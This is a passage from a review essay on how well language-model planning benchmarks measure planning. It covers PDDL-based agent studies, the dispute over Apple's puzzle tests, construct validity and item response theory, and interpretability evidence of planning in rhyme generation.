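| Mystery Blocksworld | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Meeting planning | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Trip planning | 2.0 | 6.0 |

In meeting planning, GPT-5.4 did 4 points worse with a planner than alone. The judge's variation was two to three times as large, so the difference is not evidence that the planner hurt performance. The top four rows are PlanBench tasks, where using a language model as the judge added noise for no benefit, because VAL would return the same verdict every time.

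Running a judge several times reveals only random error. The judge was most consistent on GPT-5.4's trip plans, where the answer key had the problem with travel days. An evaluator who relies on a judge therefore needs to run it several times and also have people mark a sample of the same plans.

### A hidden formal model behind plain language

An evaluator can pose planning tasks in everyday language and still check every action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, had GPT-5 translate them into plain English, and checked the translations by hand. The models saw only the English, and VAL checked their actions against the PDDL files.

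The tasks come from five domains with ten tasks each. Blocksworld and Logistics are familiar, and in Gripper a robot carries balls between rooms with two grippers. The researchers wrote the other two. LoadBalancing requires assigning web traffic to servers with limited capacity, and Hospital requires finding suitable beds for patients, where every transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. Two tasks in each domain are unsolvable, for instance because the destination city has no truck. The shortest plans for the remaining tasks have between 2 and 63 actions.

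The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In 1,200 episodes, the models planned in advance, using six prompting methods, and either submitted a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. In another 600 episodes, they worked as agents in three designs. ReAct, the simplest, writes a thought and then makes one tool call. Reflexion also stores lessons from malformed calls, and Critic has the same model review each action before executing it.

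The agents had tools for getting information, such as the rules or the current state, and a tool for acting. An illegal action ended the episode, just as it would invalidate a written plan.

The researchers prove that an agent acting step by step can always do at least as well as one that plans in advance. For any method P that produces a plan from the task description, the agent can make four looking calls that return the full description, run P in its own reasoning, carry out the plan one action at a time, and submit. The simulator starts in the same state and applies the same rules as VAL, so any plan that VAL would accept also runs legally in the simulator and reaches the goal. If P declares the task unsolvable, the agent does the same.

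The agent needs four calls to look, one for each action and one to submit, so a shortest plan of length L takes L + 5 calls. The limit was 20 calls or 3L, whichever was larger, so such a plan always fits. For the 63-step Logistics task, that is 68 calls out of 189 allowed. Every successful plan that the models wrote in advance would also have fitted, so if an agent does worse than the same model planning in advance, the environment cannot be the reason.

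All four models did worse as agents. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each one solved.

| Model | Direct request for a plan | Best prompting method | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

The study's main comparison is between 78% for planning in advance, the best of 24 combinations of model and prompt, and 40% for agents, the best of 12 combinations of model and agent design. This favors planning in advance, because its best result was picked from more combinations. Comparing a direct request with ReAct is fairer, and ReAct scored 5 to 17.5 points lower. Neither Reflexion nor Critic beat ReAct for any model. An episode with an agent cost about $0.031 on average, compared with $0.007 for planning in advance.

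The action records show how the agents failed, whereas a script that checked only the end state would have recorded only that they did not reach the goal. Illegal actions ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. The instructions advised the agents to check the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the episodes with any action they never checked. Missing checks cannot fully explain the failures, because a model planning in advance cannot check either and still did better. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time without a complete plan.

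The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. One easy case, a Gripper task in which the robot can never pick anything up, accounts for 13 of the 22 correct answers given in advance. The models almost always tried something, and they wrongly gave up on only 1 of 1,440 episodes with solvable tasks, so they were not confusing hard tasks with impossible ones. An agent that attempts an impossible task in a hospital or a server room wastes money at best. When the agents failed to recognise an unsolvable task, about nine in ten episodes ended in an illegal action.

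The study deliberately used older models that were not trained for long reasoning, because the prompting methods were designed for such models. The results therefore don't show how current reasoning models behave. The reasoning model o1-preview did better on impossible Blocksworld tasks, though still poorly. The researchers ran each combination only once. They released their tasks and code, so the obvious next step is to run the same 50 tasks with a current model.

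The formal model also limits what the test can cover. Nothing unexpected happens in its small worlds, and the description contains every fact that matters. Doing well shows that a language model can plan from a complete plain-language description, but not that it can discover missing facts.

### Whether puzzle scores predict agent work

The hidden-model study comes close to measuring how planning relates to acting. Its four models rank in the same order whether they answer a direct request or act as ReAct agents. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so the result is suggestive at most. Both scores also come from the same tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a puzzle score predicts success in a different kind of work.

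Three models appear both in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues and in DeepPlanning.

| Model | Formal tasks solved, of 360 | DeepPlanning travel | DeepPlanning shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 0.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 18.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 3.2% | 30.8% |

The three models rank in the same order on shopping as on the formal tasks, but not on travel, where the model with the best formal score did worst. The two studies may have used different reasoning settings, and three models are too few for a general conclusion.

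Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more formal tasks than the best classical planner, but it came seventh of ten models on LifePlanner's harder route and trip tasks. It solved 42 of 169, while GPT-5.4 solved 76 and Qwen3.5-27B solved 59. Dong and colleagues attribute this to stopping early, as Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest tokens of all the models and often answered before it had gathered the facts. A PDDL test cannot detect this problem because the task file supplies all the facts.

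A proper study would run a few dozen models on both puzzle and agent tests with a fixed harness, and on a third test unrelated to planning, such as translation. The third test is needed because newer models tend to be better at most things, so puzzle scores and agent scores would rise together even if planning ability had nothing to do with it.

The relation is probably loose. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents high-level plans based on experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. If planning were the main obstacle, the agents should have succeeded most of the time. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the addresses it opened directly did not exist. These are small, cheap models, and GPT-5-nano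 also judged the results, including its own. Still, better high-level planning would not have helped an agent that could not find the right button.

Agents also abandon their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then act on it in four tests, which covered web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. A program checked whether the agents carried out the steps in the declared order. They did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the test. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the web test Mind2Web, they followed 62% to 73% of plans with four or five steps, but no more than about 11% of plans with over ten.

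Software that forced the agent to follow its chosen type of plan raised success on the household tasks from 48% to 92%, and on the programming tasks from 36% to 44%. Part of the household gain may come from extra attempts, because with the type of plan that worked best on those tasks, the agent carries out several candidate plans separately and keeps the most promising result. Four independent attempts, each with a 48% chance of success, would include at least one success 93% of the time. Oota and colleagues state that the limits on execution were the same in every condition, but comparing the results with several unplanned attempts would show how much the plans themselves contributed.

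How a task is presented also affects the score. In *Can LLMs Truly Plan?*, Jung, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models 204 travel scenarios in several languages and formats. The language made little difference, but most models planned more accurately when the conditions were written in mathematical form. PDDL tests always state conditions in that kind of form, which travellers seldom use when asking a model for help.

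## The dispute over Apple's puzzle tests

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published puzzle tests that newspapers reported as a warning about the limits of AI reasoning. Within days, other people began checking the tests, and they found that some puzzles had no solution. Apple counts as a third party here because it tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, though it also develops its own AI.

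### Four puzzles of rising size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Size N | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg | Discs | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
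| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | Pairs | 11 for three pairs, then roughly in proportion to N |
| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, in a set order | Blocks | Roughly in proportion to N |

A simulator ran each answer move by move, much as VAL does, and recorded the first illegal move. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

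Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly. On small puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. (Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.) As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

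### Puzzles with no solution

River Crossing with a boat for k people can be solved only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. Apple used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Every task with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and the scores of zero on those tasks are not evidence about planning ability. The simulator accepted only a complete crossing, so even a model that correctly called the task impossible would have failed.

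In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes. They describe the problem as a change in the puzzle's dynamics, which understates it. They also point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. That is a fair reply for those models.

A Spanish group repeated the test in July 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable tasks and nearly the same prompts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, report that it had little trouble with a boat for two, which includes the three-pair task. The early failure was therefore not common to all reasoning models of the time. (Some of the group's funding came from Google.org, which had no role in the study.)

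Gemini 2.5 Pro also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Size is a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle, and this version is easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and these steps repeat until everyone is over, after 197 crossings. No actor ever leaves their agent, so the model needs only to find this routine and keep count. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which is too small for that routine.

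The replication also contains a slip. Its discussion treats tasks with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as having many solutions, although they have none under the rule given earlier in the paper.

Some failures may come from misreading the rules. Apple's revised paper prints part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on the two-pair puzzle. The model sends both actors across and then flags a violation, although both agents are still on the other bank.

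### Answers too long to write

Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but solving it takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen. Apple's format needs roughly 10 tokens per move, so a solution takes about 41,000 tokens with twelve discs and about 82,000 with thirteen, which exceeds the token limit even without any reasoning. The prompt also told models to write out the full list of moves for each solution they considered. A model that did this once and then copied the list into its answer would run out of tokens at twelve discs.

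The output required in Apple's puzzle tests grows more slowly than some critics thought. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) states that the number of tokens grows with roughly the square of the number of moves, because the format requires the whole sequence at every step. But Apple's published prompt requires only one full list of moves per solution, so the length grows in proportion to the number of moves.

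Models may also stop before they reach a limit. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluator METR, reran part of the test and reported the results in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more discs in Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working through them. Stopping early is a simpler explanation for the drop in reasoning than a fundamental limit, at least in Tower of Hanoi, but it is less convincing for Checker Jumping, where the solutions are short.

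Writing out the solution for nine discs takes only about 5,000 tokens, so the model could have tried. Chan thinks the model showed good judgement in not trying, since it can write a program that solves the puzzle at once. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a program would not show whether the model can carry out many logical steps itself. Chan is talking about a model with a code tool, while Shojaee and colleagues are talking about a model without one.

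Neither the token limit nor Chan's observation explains the results at eight discs, where a solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above twelve discs from the revised paper and noted that the collapse begins at seven or eight. They also found that the first wrong move occurs around move 40 to 50 with eight discs and around move 100 with ten, which is before the model would run out of tokens.

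Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether answer length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model had ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs and still failed consistently from about eight. The number of tokens per request also fell at that point, even though each answer was short. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs on. They made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without nearing a solution, which looks more like a failure to plan than a lack of room for the answer.

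### Slips in a long list of moves

The remaining explanation is that the models use a correct method but occasionally make a mistake in carrying it out. As in the Sokoban corridors, small error rates compound over a long solution. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete 10,000 moves without an error only about 37% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
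| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move makes accuracy fall sharply as discs are added. Apple's figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this pattern. The model solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts and nine discs in none. Eight discs take 255 moves, so a success rate of 18.2% implies that about 99.3% of moves were right. At that rate, the model would solve nine discs in 3.3% of attempts, and a set of 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. The drop to zero could therefore occur without any loss of ability between eight discs and nine.

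A constant chance of error at each move could also explain where the first error occurs. Shojaee and colleagues consider it inconsistent that a model sometimes fails before move 50 with twelve discs but gets past move 100 with ten. If that chance is 1%, 39% of attempts fail within 50 moves and 37% get past 100, whatever the number of discs.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It then failed at eight discs, where it had sometimes succeeded before, and they concluded that random sampling was not the main cause. But attempts at temperature zero are nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one attempt, and one attempt with an 18% chance of success usually fails. A model can also lose track of a disc without any randomness.

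Occasional slips don't fully explain the failures. At 99.3% accuracy per move, DeepSeek-R1 should solve a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle about 85% of the time, yet Apple reports that its accuracy collapses at that size. Something other than length makes those moves hard for the model. For River Crossing, Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples, which is plausible but untested.

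### Supplying the algorithm

Apple's most quoted finding is that models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi. If they already knew the algorithm, as Chan's run suggests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including it would not have helped. Shin (2025), in a review also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, adds that the word "can" in the prompt made using the algorithm optional.

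To answer the first objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. Again the models showed no meaningful improvement, and the researchers took this as evidence that models fail even when they only have to carry out given steps. The algorithm printed in the paper doesn't support that reading, because it works by trying every possible move and backing up when stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution itself, possibly through many dead ends.

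*LEAD* (2026) improves on the experiment by supplying the optimal strategy for both puzzles and requiring the position after every move. This separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the position.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test that separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle always had ten discs, but the model had to write only the first c moves. The discs were randomly labelled so that a memorised solution would be useless. The prompt gave an exact rule for choosing the disc, which was to write the move's number in binary and find the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right. For move 12, which is 1100 in binary, the rule gives the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Since neither the puzzle nor the rule changed, this is good evidence that errors accumulate with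 the number of moves.

### A rebuttal written as a joke

Many people first read the objections in a comment that listed Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as its first author. The human author, Alex Lawsen, worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. RCR Wireless presented the comment as Anthropic's reply to Apple in *Anthropic fires back* and later added a correction. Shin's reading group also mistook the comment for Anthropic research and corrected its review in November.

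Lawsen had meant the rebuttal to Apple's paper as a joke, and it was full of errors, as The Decoder reported. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's later account that he had intended "obvious satire" but realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about that quality.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, who defended Apple's paper, used the joke to dismiss the rebuttal. His *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* correctly calls it "error-ridden". But the rebuttal was right about River Crossing, and anyone can confirm this without trusting Lawsen or Claude. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite the rebuttal as a serious defence of the models, but their experiments don't depend on it.

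### What is left of the finding

Several reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably write out a Tower of Hanoi solution for more than about eight discs, even when given the algorithm, and this result has held up well. Shojaee and colleagues found it for models from three companies, the Spanish group found it for a fourth, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* reports a similar limit of roughly seven to eight discs for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. The limit matters to anyone who needs a long, exact plan from a model without tools.

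The results do not support the broader conclusion about planning. Tower of Hanoi has a known routine, so a failure late in a long list of moves mostly shows unreliable execution. The results for large River Crossing puzzles are invalid. The failures on short Checker Jumping and River Crossing puzzles are the most interesting remaining results, because slips in execution can't easily explain them. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with three pairs, so at least one of these failures was specific to certain models.

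Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the lift domain Miconic. At DeepSeek-R1's rate of 99.3% per move, the chance of doing so would have been about 1 in 100,000. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the improvement, because Miconic is a different puzzle and the plan was the longest of many successes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution for 20 discs, which takes just over a million moves, but the claim in its title is about MAKER, a whole system built around the language model. Both 2026 papers on Tower of Hanoi appeared months before GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how well the current leading models would do on their own on Apple's puzzles.

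Two quick checks would have prevented most of the dispute. In the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A program can search all of them in about a second and prove that no crossing exists. For Tower of Hanoi, multiplying the number of moves by the tokens per move shows that a thirteen-disc solution exceeds the token limit. Apple's researchers could have done both checks by having an ordinary search program solve every puzzle in the required answer format before they tested any language models.

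## Whether the tests measure planning

The dispute over Apple's puzzles was about what a failure proves, and successes need to be interpreted just as carefully. A valid plan shows that its actions lead from the start to the goal, but not how the model found them. The model's method matters because it affects how well the model will do on other tasks.

### Search, recipes and recall

In the three-block task where A starts on B and the goal is to have B on C, a model could search for the four-step plan by trying out actions in its reasoning, working out the resulting states and backtracking from dead ends. It could also follow a recipe for the whole domain, such as putting every block on the table first, or recall the plan from a web page about the same puzzle. All three methods produce the same four actions, so VAL's output doesn't show which one the model used.

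Large, newly generated tasks make recall unlikely. A tester can also change a rule to distinguish search from following a recipe. For example, the table might have room for only three stacks. A task with eight blocks may still have a solution, but a model that relies on the usual recipe will break this limit by putting a fourth block on the table.

The number of tokens a model uses can also suggest whether it is searching for a plan or following a recipe. Following a recipe takes more work as the plan gets longer, while searching takes more work when more dead ends look promising. A tester could give the model two tasks whose shortest plans are equally long, one of which has many promising dead ends. If the model solves both with about the same number of tokens, it probably isn't searching much.

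Models can also mix these methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows it recognising Blocksworld behind random names and then applying the recipe.

### Two views of what counts as planning

On a results-based view, any process that reliably produces valid plans for new tasks counts as planning. Outsiders can test for this without knowing how a model works internally, and they can apply the same standard to classical planners. The field also accepts methods tailored to a single domain. In the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, planners could first learn from practice tasks in each domain.

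A stricter, procedural view reserves the word "planning" for a general method that works from the stated rules and so carries over to domains that are new to the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, point out that in classical AI, planning is synonymous with search over a state space.

On the results-based view, a model with a high score should also do well on other tasks drawn in the same way, but the score implies nothing about other domains. On the procedural view, a real planner should also cope with new names, changed rules and unfamiliar domains. Belcamino and colleagues' small model did well in familiar domains and failed completely in new ones. It is a decent planner on the results-based view but not on the procedural view, because it has no general method.

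The results-based view depends on someone deciding which tasks count as new, and if they count too many, a narrow trick can be mistaken for planning. The procedural view, taken strictly, requires a method that is fast in every domain. No such method is known, and even a good general planner will fail in some domains.

In practice, which view applies depends on what the developer claims. A hospital that wants to use a model to assign beds needs reliable results on bed assignment and can ignore how the model produces them. If a developer claims that a model "can plan" without naming a domain, the claim needs evidence from unfamiliar domains.

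### What makes a test valid

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. They distinguish several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | Question | Planning example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover all important parts of the ability? | A set without unsolvable tasks leaves out recognising that no plan exists |
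| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Models that do well in Blocksworld should also do well in Sokoban |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of other abilities? | Blocksworld scores should follow Sokoban scores more closely than translation scores |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an outcome people care about? | Models with higher scores should make fewer mistakes when scheduling real patients |

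Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the makers of language-model tests provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new test or substantially changed an old one.

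Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues warn that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right.

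The exact percentages are uncertain, because two reviewers who read a random 46 of the articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024. Still, differences in reviewers' judgement are unlikely to explain the low share of articles with statistical tests, since checking whether a paper reports error bars takes little judgement.

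### Model size as a rival explanation

Evidence of convergent validity can be misleading because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) measured this effect using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. None of the 19 is a formal planning task.

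The average correlation between scores on two kinds of question was 0.64, even though the questions ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. So two planning tests that correlate at 0.6 across models of very different sizes may have little in common except that big models do well on both. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative.

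Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores. A standard version found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation the scores share and rose with model size. Kearns regards this ability as a stand-in for size and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. In this statistical model, the three largest abilities account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

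The dominant ability seems to have disappeared because Kearns replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves. Kearns instead credits the inclusion of size with showing that the ability was an illusion, but a version with the curves and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) as the version with both.

The new model also predicted scores on an unseen kind of question more accurately, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47 for an existing method. Kearns reports that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 kinds of question. The thesis gives a useful warning about size but doesn't yet offer a proven way to measure separate abilities.

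### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, test-taker i has ability θᵢ, question j has difficulty bⱼ, and the chance of a right answer is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is 2 units above difficulty and falls to 12% when it is 2 units below.

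Kearns describes a fuller version, p = c + (1 − c)σ(α(θ − b)), where c is the chance of guessing right (50% for a yes-or-no question) and α determines how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

A question may need two abilities at once. Huang and colleagues multiply the chances:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

A model that is 2 units above the difficulty on one ability and 2 units below it on the other has a chance of success of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Improving only the stronger ability cannot raise that chance above 12%.

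### Eight kinds of planning question

Huang and colleagues used this method to test whether planning is one ability or several. They took their questions from ACPBench-Hard, which tests parts of planning instead of only testing whole plans. It has 1,040 questions from 13 PDDL domains, divided equally among eight kinds. A program marks the free-form answers against the formal task.

The table shows what six of the eight kinds would look like in the three-block task. The scores are from Qwen3.5-27B when it reasoned in writing.

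| Question | Correct answer in the three-block task | Score on such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the start state allow? | Unstack A from B; pick up C | 39.2% |
| What changes when the arm unstacks A from B? | The arm holds A and B is clear; A is no longer on B or clear, and the arm is no longer empty | 76.2% |
| Which step of the two-step plan fails first? | Pick up B | 93.1% |
| Which fact can never become true? | A is on A | 56.9% |
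| Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A | 6.9% |
| Which fact must become true in every valid plan? | The arm holds A | 53.8% |

In the other two kinds, the model must give the next action towards the goal or remove unnecessary steps from a plan. A landmark is a fact that every valid plan must make true.

The models were all open, came from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families, and had at most 27 billion parameters. Each one answered directly, then with written reasoning, then as an agent that kept notes in files about the states it had explored. In the statistical analysis, each combination of model and condition counts as one test-taker.

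A two-ability model fitted the answers better than a one-ability model. The questions about allowed actions, their effects and failing steps were mainly hard on one ability, which the researchers named operational reasoning. The questions about reachability and landmarks were mainly hard on the other, which they named structural enumeration. The fitted abilities responded very differently to size and reasoning:

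| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with notes instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If this is right, a developer could report a rising average while one part of planning stands still.

Larger models may have improved at reachability questions even though the line for structural enumeration is flat. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 56.9% of those about facts, while the average in the study's comparison of answer formats was about 29%. Under the two-ability formula, such gains can be attributed to operational reasoning, because a weak model fails these questions for lack of both abilities.

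The questions about impossible actions were also too hard to show much progress, with an average score of 2.9%, partly because of their format. With written reasoning, the models got 63% right when they only had to answer yes or no, where guessing would give 50%, and 69% when they had four options, where guessing would give 25%. The answer format therefore affects what a planning test measures, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether models can come up with candidate answers themselves.

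Models can also improve without getting larger, through training on the question types. *ACPBench* (2024), the earlier multiple-choice version, reports that such training raised a Granite model with 8 billion parameters from 0% to 100% on questions about reachable facts in Logistics, and from 10% to 80% on landmarks. These gains may come partly from learning the format, but they are evidence that structural enumeration is not a fixed limit of small models.

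### How strong the case for two abilities is

Schools apply item response theory to thousands of pupils, but the comparison between one ability and two as an explanation of the scores uses 27 test-takers, which are actually nine language models in three conditions each. Each added ability requires estimating 1,089 more parameters.

Researchers use several measures to decide whether a better fit justifies the extra parameters. AIC is 2d − 2 ln L, where d is the number of estimated parameters and L is the likelihood of the observed answers under the model. BIC replaces 2d with d ln m, where m is the sample size. In cross-validation, researchers fit the model to some of the answers and measure its error in predicting the rest. Lower values are better on all three measures.

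| Abilities | AIC | BIC as published | BIC with m = 27 | Error on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21,245 | 21,460 | 22,656 | 0.357 |
| Two | 20,978 | 21,408 | 23,801 | 0.325 |
| Three | 22,824 | 23,468 | 27,057 | 0.321 |
| Four | 24,773 | 25,632 | 30,418 | 0.319 |

AIC favours two abilities, and cross-validation slightly favours four. The published BIC also favours two, but the gap between the AIC and BIC columns implies that it was calculated with a sample size of 9, the number of models. BIC favours one ability at any sample size above 9, including the full 27 test-takers. Huang and colleagues chose two as the best balance of fit and simplicity.

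They also compared their formula with one that lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other. It did hardly better than a one-ability model, and they took this as a sign that neither ability can make up for the other. But the formula they tested, σ(θᵢ₁ + θᵢ₂ − dⱼ), just adds the two abilities. The sum is one number per test-taker, so this is the one-ability model in another form and could not have done much better. A fair comparison would allow the weights on the two abilities to vary from question to question.

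The comparison also omits a one-ability model in which questions differ in sharpness, as with the α in Kearns's version. The cross-validation result is decent evidence that the simplest one-ability model is too simple, but it doesn't establish how many abilities there are. The largest commercial models may also have a different profile.

The most direct evidence for a separate weakness comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a list of the facts that a classical planner had shown to be reachable, its score on questions about unreachable facts rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. An incomplete list lowered the score to 36.9%, and filler text of the same length made no difference, so the model was using the content of the list. When the model had to produce the list itself by writing a program, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because the program misrepresented the task.

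The extra information did not help much with the other two kinds of structural question, however. The landmark score fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.3%. The score on impossible actions rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, although a model given a complete list of possible actions only has to name an action that isn't on it. (The researchers shortened the longest lists.) Having to produce the list clearly limits the model's score on reachable facts, but something else must be limiting its score on impossible actions.

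### Looking inside the model

Other researchers have tried to infer how models produce plans from the mistakes they make. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, found that 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action, and they saw no clear evidence that the models were tracking the state. By contrast, Belcamino and colleagues' small model produced plans that mostly obeyed the rules but did not head directly for the goal. Both kinds of mistake are only indirect evidence, since a bad first action can also come from misreading the task.

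A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Huang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own verdicts on the same answers were right 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, and in 18% both were wrong.

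The researchers interpret the 32% as knowledge that the model has but fails to express. That is plausible for questions about the effects of an action, where the probe reached 88%. But the probe learned from correct answers and the model did not, so the probe may have derived the verdict from raw information that the model never combined. The distinction also did not predict which questions extra information would help the model answer. With that information, the model corrected its answers to 12.2% of the questions where only the probe had been right and 14.3% of those where both had been wrong, a difference well within chance.

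Small choices in such analyses can reverse the result. An earlier version of the study reported that 50 selected neurons predicted question difficulty better than a whole layer of the network. When the researchers chose the neurons without using the questions held back for testing, the whole layer predicted difficulty better.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known internal evidence of planning comes from poetry. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish improvising, in which a model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end, from planning, in which it picks "rabbit" in advance and writes a line that leads there. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for "rabbit" (patterns of activation linked to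 that word), the model wrote a different line, which showed that the features had helped cause the original output.

The paper defines planning as requiring an internal representation of a future word that is active early and influences all the words leading up to it. A probe can test only whether the representation is there, so testing its influence requires changing the activations and seeing whether the text changes.

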